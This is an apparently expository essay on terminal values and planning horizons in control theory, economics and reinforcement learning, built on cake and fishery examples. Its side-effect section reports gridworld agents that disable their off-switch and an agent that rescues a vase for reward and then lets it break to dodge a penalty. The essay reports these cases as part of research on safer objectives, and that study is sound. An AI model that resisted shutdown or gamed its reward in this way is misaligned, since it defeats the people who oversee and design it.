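Here T is the length of each plan, τ is the time between one plan and the next, d is the initial distance from the steady state, and r is the rate at which the best control brings the system back. Lengthening the plan by 1/r divides this bound by e^(k+1), or about 20 when k is 2. Even with no terminal penalty, the same extension divides a similar bound by at least e², or about 7. The extra cost from using the approximation is smaller still, because the extension divides its bound by the square of these factors.

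Errors in the terminal value do little harm in such problems because the system is almost back at its steady state when each plan ends, and the true remaining cost from there is close to zero. The result also holds only for sufficiently long plans that start near the steady state. The fishery is similar because the fleet can maintain the fish stock, but a cake has no steady state until it has all been eaten. Errors in the terminal value therefore matter most for stocks that don't regrow.

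### Bonuses in reinforcement learning

AI researchers came across terminal values while trying to avoid them. A reinforcement-learning agent usually trains in episodes, and designers often add bonuses for progress to speed up learning. A badly chosen bonus can change which behaviour is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a safe kind of bonus in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward of β·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step from s to s′.

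Over a whole episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, a path that earned G without the bonuses now earns

G + βᵀ·Φ(final state) − Φ(first state),

where T is the number of steps. The agent can't affect the first state. If β is below 1, the potentials are bounded and the episode never ends, the term for the final state shrinks to zero, so the bonuses don't alter the best policy. In an episode that does end, the term remains and depends on where the agent finishes. Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this can change the best policy, and proposed giving every final state a potential of zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the condition more generally: the agent's actions must not affect the leftover term.

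That leftover term is a terminal value. Suppose the designer gives a plate with x units of cake the potential 0.2x and does not discount. The eater then loses 0.2 in reward for each unit she eats, so she behaves as she would with a salvage reward of 0.2, eating 5 units a day and leaving 50. If the potential instead drops to zero at the end of the last day, she also loses 0.2 for each unit she leaves. Her total loss is then 20 whatever she does, so she finishes the cake.

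So setting the final potential to zero protects the original objective but also removes any reason to leave something behind. Grzes's convention suits a designer who wants only faster learning, but one who wants the agent to preserve something needs a potential that isn't zero at the end. Even among those who want faster learning, not everyone follows the convention. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only reward is for reaching a goal, zero potentials at the end give the same total reward to every episode that misses the goal. Its method does not set those potentials to zero.

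### Keeping later tasks possible

An AI agent can leave many things behind besides fish, and a designer can't put a price on each of them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suggest scoring the final state by what the agent could still do from there. If it breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, it can't put flowers in the vase afterwards. Their agent receives an extra reward for every state s that it enters:

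w · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i)·Vᵢ(s).

Each possible future task i is to reach one particular state of the world. F(i) is the probability that the task comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is β raised to the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from s, or zero if the task has become impossible. The designer sets the weight w as high as possible without stopping the agent from finishing its present task. D(s) is 1 in the final state and 1 − β in earlier ones, because Krakovna and colleagues treat 1 − β as the chance that the present task ends at any given step. *Be Considerate* (2021) sets out the two cases separately, which makes the link with salvage rewards clear. If β is 1, the agent receives the future-task reward only once, for the state in which it finishes.

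Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as equally likely to be a future goal, so nobody has to tell the agent that people prefer intact vases. An intact vase scores higher because the agent can still break it but can't mend a broken one.

They tested the reward in gridworlds, which are small puzzles on a grid of squares. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In another, the agent must move a box and can push it either to the side or into a corner, where it stays stuck. In a third, the agent collects two coins and can save time by pushing two boxes where it can't retrieve them. In the fourth, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi to a customer, and the test is whether the agent leaves the dish alone. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode for agents that computed the rewards exactly.

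| Extra reward | Vase broken | Box stuck | Boxes stuck while collecting coins | Sushi taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| For future tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state loses that reward as soon as its task requires one irreversible step. After that, it has no reason to avoid further damage. The future-task reward avoids this problem because the agent is still rewarded for keeping many other tasks possible.

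But the future-task reward led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the dish, every task that involves it becomes impossible, so the agent gains by keeping it from the customer. Similarly, a salvage reward for fish gives a fleet a reason to drive its neighbours away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a baseline, a description of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. When the outcome of every action is certain, the agent's reward for each task is the smaller of two values, one calculated from its own final state and one from the baseline. They prove that an agent with no other task then does best by following the baseline.

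The proof doesn't cover an agent that has something else to gain. Suppose a neighbour would catch 20 of the 100 fish, so the baseline leaves 80. The fleet could catch 20 itself, stop the neighbour from fishing, and still receive the full payment for 80.

The exact calculation also scales badly, and it ran out of memory with three boxes. Krakovna and colleagues then estimated the reward with a small neural network. With the baseline, the agent interfered with the sushi in about 5% of episodes. In the three-box puzzle, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

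### Charging for lost options during the task

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalizes the agent during the task. In the cake example, a penalty of 0.2 for each unit eaten has the same effect as a reward of 0.2 for each unit left, so the two approaches are closely related. The stock in this method is the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each action, the agent calculates how much it could earn on each goal after taking the action and after doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences, divides the sum by the total it could earn after doing nothing, multiplies by a weight w, and subtracts the result from its reward.

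The method penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A salvage reward for options would encourage an agent to keep as many as possible, which would give it a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would then have none. Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent could disable its off-switch. A version that penalized only losses disabled the switch, while the full version, which looked nine steps ahead, left it alone. A simpler version that compared only single steps failed this test, because disabling the switch one step before shutdown looked like a small change. In two other gridworlds, an ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner and bumped into a person. The full version avoided both and still reached its goal. The standard setting used 30 random auxiliary goals, but as few as five were enough to make the agent cautious.

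These tests don't show what an agent would do just before an end date it knew about, because although episodes lasted at most 20 steps, the agents couldn't see how many had passed. Reaching the goal also ended the episode, and after that the agent could earn nothing more on any auxiliary goal, just as the optimizer that empties the cake plate gets no value from anything left after the last step. The agent therefore received the full penalty w for finishing, however tidy the world it left behind, and with w above 1 it never finished.

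### Improving the measurement instead of the stock

A terminal value rewards whatever the designer measures. Suppose the bay holds 100 units of fish, spread evenly. An inspector counts the fish in one tenth of the bay, multiplies by ten, and pays the fleet 1.1 for each unit in the estimate. If the fleet catches the 90 units outside the surveyed water, the inspector still estimates 100. The fleet earns 90 from its catch and 110 from the inspector, for a total of 200, compared with 110 for leaving all the fish alone. Raising the payment per unit would not protect the fish outside the surveyed water, because catching them does not lower the estimate.

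A terminal constraint has the same weakness, since the fleet could meet a minimum of 80 by leaving 8 units in the surveyed water. The flat payment is worse in one respect, because the fleet would profit from every extra fish it herded there. Limiting the payment to 80 units removes that incentive. Choosing the survey area at random after the fleet has finished goes further, because each fish then has a one-in-ten chance of counting as ten, so the expected payment for leaving it is 1.1 wherever it swims.

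Turner and colleagues observed this kind of gaming in a gridworld where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it fell off and broke. Some versions of the agent were penalized for any difference between the current state and what would have happened if they had never acted. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the penalty continued as long as the vase was intact. The agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Turner and colleagues solved this by comparing each action with doing nothing *from the current state onward*. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by destroying it.

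Krakovna and colleagues object that this comparison gives an agent no reason to stop damage already under way. In their example, an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline of doing nothing includes a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. They recommend comparing instead with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. That gives it a reason to close the door, but the same kind of comparison led Turner's agents to break the vase.

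A measure can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both methods protect the agent's own options. An agent that locks a tool shed and keeps the key can still do every later task itself, but nobody else can do any of them. The paper proposes instead that the agent first satisfy a constraint on harm to the people affected, and pursue its own objective only within that constraint.

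More recent work tries to correct the weight w while the agent is running. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) notes that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose w. In its method, several overseers score each action, and the system raises the weight after observed harm and lowers it after safe actions. In the long run, this keeps the rate of observed harm near a chosen target. But harm that appears only after the horizon comes too late to change the weight.

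Delayed payment has the same problem. If the inspector waited to pay until year fifteen, when the catches would show how many fish had survived, a fleet whose objective stops in year ten would give the payment zero weight. The inspector therefore has to pay by year ten, based on a forecast that the fleet can try to influence.

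## Moving the end date forward as time passes

If the fleet drew up a new ten-year plan every year, the plan made in year six would be the first to include a payment in year fifteen. Control engineers call this a receding horizon, or model predictive control. The planner measures the current state, finds the best plan for the next N periods, carries out only the first step, and then repeats the process from the resulting state. The objective still gives zero weight to everything after the Nth period, but that period is always N − 1 periods away.

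Economists took up the idea in the same decade as the dispute over final capital stocks. Steven Goldman wrote about it in *Optimal Growth and Continual Planning Revision* (1968) and *Sequential Planning and Continual Planning Revision* (1969). Later economists use the term "rolling plans", as in *Adaptive Rolling Plans Are Good*.

The main argument for the method is that the end effect appears in the last steps of each plan, which nobody carries out. In the fishery where utility equals the catch, the fleet takes 20 units in the first year, the stock grows back to 100, and the next plan postpones the final harvest of all 100 units by a year. A fleet with N = 1 catches all the fish immediately, but with any N of at least 2 it can sustain the catch forever, since even a two-year plan takes 20 units now and leaves the harvest of 100 for next year.

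Replanning also corrects for surprises. If disease cuts the stock to 70 units, the next plan suspends fishing for a year, takes 7.5 units the year after and then goes back to 20. The planner also doesn't need to choose a final stock or assign it a value. *Stability and performance in transient average constrained economic MPC without terminal constraints* (Rosenfelder, Köhler and Allgöwer, 2019) reports that engineers often leave out such terminal conditions because these are complicated to design and can limit the range of states in which a controller works.

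### The turnpike

Suppose the fishery starts with 50 units instead of 100. The best ten-year plan is to catch nothing for three years, 17.7 units in the fourth year, 20 a year for the next five, and 100 in the last. Long optimal plans often move to a good steady state, stay near it for most of the time, and depart from it at the end. Economists call the steady state a turnpike, after the American toll road, because a driver on a long journey will go out of her way to reach the fast road and leave it only near her destination.

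Breiten and Pfeiffer (2018), in *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control*, prove this for a class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. At time t in a plan of length T, the distance from the steady state is at most

M·(e^(−λt) + e^(−λ(T − t))).

The first term shrinks as the plan moves away from its starting point, and the second grows as the end approaches. Since M and λ don't depend on T, a longer plan has a longer middle but about the same beginning and end.

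With a receding horizon, the optimizer still approaches the turnpike but never leaves it, provided that N is long enough for the first step of each plan to come before the departure begins. With logarithmic utility, the fleet starts to run down the stock four years before the horizon, so a fleet that makes four-year plans carries out the first step of a rundown every year. It catches a quarter of the stock and the rest grows by 25%, so the stock shrinks by 6% a year. After fifty years, 4 of the 100 units remain. With five-year plans, the fleet catches a fifth of the stock, which growth exactly replaces, so a full fishery stays full but a stock of 50 doesn't recover. Six-year plans also let a depleted stock recover, by about 4% a year.

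### What engineers can prove

The fishery has a simple reason for averaging 20 units a year under long enough plans. Write Vₙ(x) for the highest total catch in n years from a stock of x. This year's catch is the total for the whole plan minus what the plan expects from the remaining N − 1 years, or V_N(x) − V_{N−1}(x′), where x′ is next year's stock. Adding a year to a long plan adds one more year at the steady state, as when the total rises from 280 in ten years to 300 in eleven. So V_{N−1}(x′) is V_N(x′) − 20, and this year's catch is

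20 + V_N(x) − V_N(x′).

Over many years the V terms cancel, except for the first and the last. Both are bounded, so the average catch approaches 20.

Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Economic Model Predictive Control without Terminal Conditions*, use the same reasoning for systems with bounded disturbances, building on a result Lars Grüne published in 2013. They prove that the long-run average cost exceeds the cost of the best steady state by at most an error that vanishes as N grows. The theorem requires no terminal value or terminal constraint, but the states and actions must stay within bounds, and the cost must not jump. The controller must also be able to approach the best steady state at an exponential rate from every permitted start, and to steer between any two states close to it.

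The most demanding assumption is strict dissipativity. It requires a bounded function λ, which can be read as the value stored in each state, such that

cost − steady-state cost + λ(x) − λ(x′) ≥ ρ,

where ρ is positive away from the steady state and grows with the distance from it. A planner can make one period cheaper than the steady state by running something down, but then the stored value falls by more than the saving. Because λ is bounded, such savings can't continue forever. Rosenfelder and colleagues use this to count the periods a good plan spends away from the turnpike. The left-hand sides add up to no more than some constant C over the whole plan, and every period further than a distance ε from the steady state contributes at least ρ(ε). At most C/ρ(ε) periods can therefore be that far away, however long the plan is.

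A guarantee of the best possible long-run average still allows arbitrarily bad costs over any finite stretch, as Mair, Schwenkel and colleagues (2026) point out in *On stability and non-averaged performance of economic MPC with terminal conditions*. For example, a fleet that catches nothing for its first thirty years and 20 units a year after that still averages 20 in the long run. For a cake, the guarantee rules nothing out, because the average amount eaten per day over an endless future is zero however the cake is eaten.

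Mair and colleagues instead bound the total cost for systems that perform best in a cycle. In their example, a state between −1 and 1 can move by up to 1 each period. Standing still costs at least 1 per period, while swinging from −1 to 0 to 1 and back costs 1 and −1 in turn, an average of zero. A controller that looked five steps ahead from 0.3 reached the cycle in two steps and stayed on it. The running total of costs on this cycle alternates between 1 and 0 without converging, so they measure performance by the average of the running totals, which converges to a half. By this measure, the controller's excess over the best possible cost approaches zero as N grows. The proof covers only cycles that pass through each state once per round, which excludes their own example. The method also uses both a terminal value and a terminal constraint, so this stronger guarantee does not apply to a receding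 horizon alone.

### The cake still runs out

Consider the eater with 100 units of cake, strictly concave utility and no discounting. The best plan for N days divides the cake equally, so she eats 1/N of it today. Tomorrow she makes a new N-day plan and eats 1/N of what is left. After t days, the share that remains is

(1 − 1/N)ᵗ.

With N = 10, she eats 10 units, then 9, then 8.1, and has 34.9 units left after ten days. With logarithmic utility, the eater with no horizon and β = 0.9 takes the same portions, because her daily share is 1 − β. The portions match for any N if β = 1 − 1/N. So an eater who weighs all the days in her plan equally behaves as if she were impatient, or as if each day had a one-in-N chance of being the last. With other utility functions, the matching β is different. For N = 10, it is 0.81 if doubling a portion cuts marginal utility to a quarter. If the eater with the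 moving end date has logarithmic utility and also discounts at 0.9, she eats 15.4% of the remaining cake each day and has 18.9 units left after ten days.

A receding horizon slows the depletion of the cake without preventing it. To have half the cake left after fifty days, the eater would need to plan 73 days ahead each day. A horizon that lengthens over time slows depletion further. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter considers discounting schemes under which an agent's effective horizon grows roughly in proportion to its age. If the eater adds one day to N every day, the share left after t days is (N − 1)/(N + t − 1), where N is the length of her first plan. This share also tends to zero, but much more slowly than when N stays constant.

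| Units left of 100 | After 10 days | After 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end after 10 days | 0 | 0 |
| Receding horizon, N = 10 | 34.9 | 0.5 |
| Receding horizon, N = 30 | 71.2 | 18.4 |
| N = 10 at first, one day longer each day | 47.4 | 15.3 |

The eater never follows her own plans. On the first day she plans to eat 10 units on the second, but when the second day comes she eats 9, because day eleven now counts and she has to save food for it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls this time inconsistency and treats it as bad planning, since the agent wrongly predicts her own actions. It cites Lattimore and Hutter for the result that a sliding horizon of fixed size is time-inconsistent, while a fixed lifetime is consistent. (Their earlier paper on the subject, *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), cites a 1980 article by Goldman on consistent plans.)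 Consistency requires the relative weight of any two future days to stay the same. With N = 10, day eleven has no weight when the eater plans on day one, but has the same weight as day ten when she plans on day two.

Consistency is no protection for the cake, of course. The eater with a fixed end date carries out her plan exactly and leaves nothing.

*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) explains why a planner who foresees her own revisions defeats the purpose of a receding horizon. To predict tomorrow's decision, she has to consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, which is one day further away, so she may as well adopt that horizon today. The same argument applies to each following day, which pushes the horizon into the distant future. A receding horizon therefore remains a separate method only if the planner ignores the fact that she will replan. Ignoring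 this helps later days here, but it can also do harm.

### Investments that pay too late

Suppose planting a wood costs 1 unit today and yields 20 units of timber in sixty years. A planner whose end date is always N = 30 years away counts the cost but not the timber. This is true every year, so she never plants. A planner with a fixed end date a hundred years away would plant in each of the first forty years. So for slow investments, a moving end date can be worse than a fixed one that is far enough away.

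With five-year plans, the fleet always counts four years of the hatchery's extra catch, which is enough to cover its cost, so it builds the hatchery whenever it has the chance instead of refusing from year seven on. With four-year plans, it counts only three years of extra catch, which is too little, so it never builds. Yet four-year plans are long enough to keep the fish stock intact forever when utility equals the catch, so an N that protects one asset can be too short for another.

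No fixed N avoids the problem entirely. Hutter observes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. A planner who starts with N = 30 and increases N by one each year would plant the wood in year 32. She would plant at once if her terminal value gave enough credit for half-grown trees.

### Always planning to eat later

A receding horizon can also fail when the best plan leaves everything to the last step. Suppose the cake grows by 10% overnight and utility is linear, with no discounting. Each unit left today becomes 1.1 units tomorrow, so the best plan for N days is to eat nothing until the last day. An eater with a fixed end after ten days waits and then eats 236 units. An eater with a receding horizon also plans to wait, but she makes a new N-day plan each day, so she never eats anything. This happens for every N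 of at least 2, so a longer horizon does not help.

The fleet avoids this trap only because the fish population stops growing at 100 units. Once 80 units in the water are enough for the population to reach that limit, leaving more gains nothing, so the fleet catches the rest. If the population could grow without limit, the same fleet would keep waiting and never fish.

Hutter gives a simple example of the problem. An agent receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k if it first chooses a certain action in step k, and nothing before then, so waiting always raises the reward. An agent with a known lifespan waits until its last step. As the lifespan grows without limit, the agent never acts and earns zero, although it could have earned almost 1. An agent with a receding horizon also never acts, even if each plan covers only two steps, because acting in the second step always looks better than acting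 now.

Discounting removes the delay here. With β = 0.9, the agent acts in step four and receives 0.75, because waiting for 0.8 a step later would be worth only 0.72. Discounting helps less with the growing cake, where the eater still waits forever if β is above 1/1.1 (about 0.91) and eats everything on the first day if β is below that.

With concave utility, a government does not postpone all of its consumption. In the economy used earlier to reproduce Chakravarty's results, capital yields a third of its value in output each year. A government that makes a new twenty-year plan at every moment, with no discounting and no required final stock, always consumes less than 1% of output, though the amount rises as the economy grows. If it kept to one plan, its consumption would grow by more than half each year as it ran down its capital. Because it keeps revising the plan, it never reaches the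 years of high consumption that were supposed to justify the saving.

### Costs that stay beyond the horizon

A planner can postpone costs in the same way. Suppose that every year she makes a new ten-year plan and refinances a debt with a new eleven-year loan, adding the interest to what she owes. Repayment always falls just after the end of her current plan, so no plan ever includes a payment. At 5% interest, the debt grows to more than eleven times its original size after fifty years.

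*Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (Grüne and Zanon, 2024) studies systems whose state can grow without limit for a similar reason. In its simplest example, the state x becomes 2x + u in the next step, where u is the controller's action and the cost is u². The state is like a debt that doubles each period, and the cost is like the pain of making payments. Doing nothing costs zero, and every other plan costs more. So the controller does nothing for any N, and a debt of 1 becomes 1,024 after ten steps. Even an infinite plan would do nothing, because the cost doesn't include the debt itself.

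Their second example is

x′ = 2x + x³ + 1 + u,

again with cost u². With u = 0, the system can rest at x ≈ −0.682, where x′ equals x. But it rests there like a pencil on its point, because near this value each step more than triples any deviation. Starting from −0.6, the uncontrolled state goes to −0.416, 0.096, 1.19, 5.08 and then about 143. A small push at the start would have kept it in place. The controller never gives that push, since with no terminal value every plan does best by spending nothing.

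This system fails the test for strict dissipativity because its stored value has no lower limit. The state can drift away indefinitely without any loss in the objective. Grüne and Zanon discuss two remedies. The designer can forbid states outside a bounded range, so that the stored value cannot fall without limit, or add a terminal cost that grows fast enough to outweigh the fall. For the doubling debt, any positive multiple of x² works as the terminal cost if the plans are long enough. With a terminal cost of x² and two-step plans, the controller pays enough to shrink the debt by a third each period.

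For the second system, a terminal cost of 2x² brings the state close to its resting point, and closer with N = 5 than with N = 3. The state doesn't settle exactly there because 2x² is lowest at zero, which pulls the end of each plan towards the wrong place. With N = 1, the pull is also too weak, and the state still runs away. A terminal cost of x² + 1.365x removes the error. Apart from a constant, it is the squared distance from −0.682, and with N = 3 the state settles on the resting point up to rounding error. The designer doesn't need the full value function for this, but does need to know where the system should rest.

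### How long is long enough?

*How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact test of whether a plan is long enough for batteries and other stores that buy and sell power at forecast prices. The operator carries out the first 24 hours of each plan. The plan is long enough if the decisions for those hours would remain optimal whatever the prices were after the plan ends.

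To check this, the operator solves the problem twice, once requiring the store to end at the lowest level it could reach and once at the highest. The plan is long enough if both solutions can leave the same amount of energy in the store after the first day, and too short otherwise. The test works because, for any final level in between, some best plan lies between the two extremes, much as in Brock and Mitra's theorem. The fishery passes a similar test with N = 2 when utility equals the catch, because the fleet leaves 80 units after the first year whether it has to end with nothing in the water or with 100 units.

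Prat and colleagues applied the test to four simulated stores, using Danish electricity prices from the autumn of 2024. Operators commonly plan 48 hours ahead. A store that charges in 12 hours often needed a longer plan than that, and one that charges in 56 hours always needed a much longer one. The longest requirement was 410 hours. Energy losses in charging and discharging tended to lengthen the required plan, while leakage shortened it, because a leaky store gains little from holding energy for distant prices. The order of prices also mattered. For one day, rearranging the same set of later prices made the required length vary from 36 to 91 hours.

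The next table shows how much less profit the operator made over three months with shorter plans than with plans that passed the test. The one-day plan had to return the store to its starting level, which is a terminal constraint.

| Store | One day, fixed final level | Two days | Five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Fast, with high losses | 41% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Slow | 36% | 10% | 0.2% |
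| Slow, with leakage | 127% | 49% | 0.2% |

For the slow store with leakage, the one-day plan lost about €11, while plans that were long enough earned €41. The constraint kept the store near half full, but the best strategy was to keep it nearly empty. Five-day plans lost almost nothing even though they often failed the test, so the test is much stricter than an operator who cares only about profit needs. The comparison also assumes that the operator knows prices in advance. An operator who must forecast them gains less from a long plan, because forecasts for the second week are much less reliable than those for the next day.

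Sometimes the required final state affects today's decision no matter how far ahead the plan extends. Suppose a battery returns 81% of the energy put into it, power sells for €100 today, and every later price lies between €81 and €100. If the battery must end empty, the operator should sell today, when the price is highest. If it must end full, she should keep the energy, because replacing it later would cost more than she earns from selling it.

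### Someone has to revise the plan

Even 410 hours is short compared with the life of a battery, so for most of that life the operator can ignore the date on which the battery will be scrapped. Prat and colleagues note that their method no longer fits as that date approaches. The fishery has the same problem if the fleet learns that it will lose its licence after year 40. Its plans can't extend past that year, so from year 32 the ten-year plans get shorter, and the end effect returns in full, with the fleet taking all the fish in year 40.

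An unforeseen end to the replanning can be just as damaging. Each plan still ends with the fleet catching all the fish, and the stock survives only because a new plan replaces the old one in time. Suppose the agency that draws up the plans closes after year 30, and the fleet keeps following the last plan. With two-year plans, the fleet takes the whole stock in year 31. With ten-year plans, it takes 20 units a year through year 38 and all 100 in year 39, unless someone revises the plan before then.

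## Planning without a known end date

A receding horizon keeps a last date in every plan and relies on someone to move it. Another tradition in economics and philosophy rejects having a last date. Dutta traces this tradition to A. C. Pigou, Frank Ramsey and John Rawls. Pigou and Rawls objected that a finite horizon is biased against the consumption of future generations. If all generations of a nation deserve equal concern, its planners should count every one of them, with no horizon and no discounting. In 1928, Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, though he included a discount rate in part of his analysis. *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain* (Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre, 2010) quotes his objection with approval.

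Another argument for planning over an infinite future doesn't depend on ethics. As Chakravarty had noted, a planner can't value the final stock without looking past the end date. Weitzman (1973), in *Duality Theory for Infinite Horizon Convex Models*, points out that the planner must therefore solve a second problem for the period after that date, then a third for the period after that, and so on without end. He saw planning over an infinite future as the only way to avoid this. Tjalling Koopmans had made a similar point at a Vatican conference in 1963, published in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*.

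Mirrlees and Stern (1972), in *Fairly Good Plans*, estimated the loss from a cutoff in a simple growing economy whose plan had to end on the best path of steady growth. If the country saved half its output, it reached that path in 33 years, and the loss compared with the best infinite plan was equivalent to giving up about 5.5% of consumption forever. Saving 40% took 47 years and reduced the loss to 1.3%, while saving 35% took 62 years and reduced it to 0.3%. Mirrlees and Stern concluded that short horizons need special justification, but added that regularly revising the plan might make them satisfactory.

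### A cake with no best plan

Mirrlees and Stern could measure these losses because their economy has a best infinite plan. The undiscounted cake problem has no such plan. As the horizon lengthens, the best finite plan gets closer to never eating. If utility is the square root of the portion, the highest total utility rises from 32 over ten days to 316 over a thousand and keeps growing without limit, but never eating gives a total of zero.

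Dutta credits the example to a 1967 paper by the mathematician David Gale, who used it again in *A mathematical theory of optimal economic development* (1968). Gale compared infinite plans by their running totals, because the full totals may be infinite. One plan *overtakes* another if its running total is higher from some date on. A plan c *catches up* with a plan c′ if

lim inf (as T → ∞) of Σₜ₌₁ᵀ [u(cₜ) − u(c′ₜ)] ≥ 0.

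One plan catches up with another if, for any positive amount, however small, the other plan's lead stays below that amount from some date on. A plan is optimal if it catches up with every other plan that starts from the same stock.

This criterion works well for the fishery where utility equals the catch. Taking 20 units a year forever is optimal. A fleet that takes all the fish in one year loses its lead within four years and then falls steadily behind. The criterion can't rank every pair of plans, though, as Mirrlees and Stern note about an equivalent comparison. If one plan leads by a unit after every odd year and another leads by a unit after every even year, neither stays ahead, so the criterion can't rank them.

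Gale showed that no plan for eating the cake is optimal under the criterion. Equal positive portions every day would eventually add up to more than the whole cake, so any plan that includes eating has two consecutive days with different portions. Replacing both portions with their average increases total utility, because utility is strictly concave, and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, so the new plan moves ahead and stays ahead. For example, someone who eats a tenth of the remaining cake each day eats 10 units of a 100-unit cake on the first day and 9 on the second. Eating 9.5 on both days raises her total by about 0.003 with logarithmic utility. The new plan can be improved in the same way, because she still eats 9.5 units on the second day and 8.1 on the third. Every plan that includes eating can therefore be improved, and any such plan overtakes never eating.

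Growth doesn't always solve the problem. Gale proved that when an extra unit saved always yields more than one unit later, there is an optimal plan if utility has an upper limit, but not if it has none. Suppose the cake grows by 10% overnight. With logarithmic utility, the eater always gains by postponing more of her consumption. With utility of −1/c, which never rises above zero, her best plan is to eat 4.7 units on the first day and about 4.9% more each day after that. The theorem doesn't cover a cake that doesn't grow, and an upper limit on utility would not help there.

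Gale notes that the ordinary cake problem could have a best plan if the eater's utility also depended, in a strictly concave way, on how much she saves. But she would then value saved cake for its own sake, which changes her goal without solving the original problem.

### Choosing only the opening

Peter Hammond and James Mirrlees looked for something weaker than an optimal infinite plan. In their approach, planners need to commit only to the opening of a plan, which Hammond calls an "overture", and can choose the rest when they know more. Hammond recalls in Mongin (2019), *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, that Mirrlees suggested the idea to deal with some special cases where no optimal plan exists.

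Let V_T be the highest total obtainable over T periods, and let V_T(N) be the highest total if the first N periods must follow a given plan. The plan is *agreeable* if, for every N,

V_T − V_T(N) → 0 as T → ∞.

A planner who follows the plan's opening loses almost nothing, whichever distant end date turns out to be right. According to Hammond's abstracts on the University of Warwick's *Growth and Exhaustible Resources* page, this holds only if the horizon is long and the planner learns it early enough.

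In the fishery, catching 20 units a year is agreeable. If utility equals the catch, the fleet loses nothing as long as it learns the end date a year ahead. With logarithmic utility, it needs four years' notice, because running down the stock optimally takes four years. In both cases, once the fleet knows the end date, it catches every fish by then. An agreeable plan lets planners delay choosing a horizon, but it does not protect the resources that remain when they choose one.

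The cake is a harder test. With square-root utility, the highest possible total over T days is 10√T. The table shows how much utility the eater loses with each of two first-day portions if they divide the rest equally over the remaining days.

| Length of the plan | Best total | Loss from eating 1 unit on day one | Loss from eating nothing on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
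| 10,000 days | 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 days | 10,000 | 49.1 | 0.005 |

The loss from eating any fixed amount grows as the horizon lengthens, while the loss from fasting for any fixed number of days shrinks to zero. The only agreeable plan is never to eat. Following any initial stretch of this plan is harmless if someone eventually announces an end date, but if nobody does, the eater starves without eating any of the cake.

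With logarithmic utility, no agreeable plan exists. Hammond's results imply that, in a problem like this one, an agreeable plan must be the limit of the finite plans, which is to eat nothing. But with this utility function, even one day without food has a utility of minus infinity. Starting with a small portion doesn't work either. A first portion of 0.1 units is optimal for a plan of 1,000 days, but it lowers total utility by 6.7 over 10,000 days and by about 94 over 100,000 days.

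These losses are smaller than they sound. Even the last one is equivalent to shrinking every portion by less than 0.1%. The test adds up tiny daily losses over the whole plan, so it can reject an opening that a sensible eater would hardly mind. Dutta judged the work on agreeable plans largely inconclusive, because it established when such plans exist and how they relate to optimal plans only in very special cases.

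### An end that could come in any period

Instead of waiting for an end date, the planner can assign a probability to each possible one. Suppose that every period has the same chance, h, of being the last. The eater enjoys her first portion for certain, her second with probability 1 − h, and her third with probability (1 − h)². Her expected total is therefore

u(c₁) + (1 − h)·u(c₂) + (1 − h)²·u(c₃) + …

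This is the objective of someone with no end date and a discount factor of β = 1 − h. Llavador and his co-authors derive it for a planner who cares equally about all generations but knows humanity could become extinct. They consider this risk of extinction the soundest justification for discounting utility. This justification also answers Ramsey's objection, since a later generation gets less weight only because it may never exist.

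With logarithmic utility and h = 0.1, the eater takes a tenth of the remaining cake each day. She would do the same under a receding horizon with N = 10, but now she predicts her own behaviour correctly. If the world has not ended by tomorrow, the daily chance of its ending will still be one in ten, so she will have no reason to change her plan.

However, she is not trying to leave anything behind. Weitzman proved that a plan with a finite total is optimal only if the value of the remaining stock, measured at its shadow price today, shrinks to zero in the long run. This is the infinite counterpart of the condition x·λ = 0. On her best path the shadow price is 0.1 per unit, so the half unit left after fifty days is worth 0.05, and that value keeps falling. If she ate 5 units on the first day instead of 10 and cut her portion by a tenth each day, she would leave 50 units uneaten forever, and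 the remaining stock would always be worth more than 10.

The amount left at the end therefore depends on when the end happens to come. On average, it comes after ten days, with 47 units still on the plate. An eater who knew that the end would come after exactly ten days would have eaten them all.

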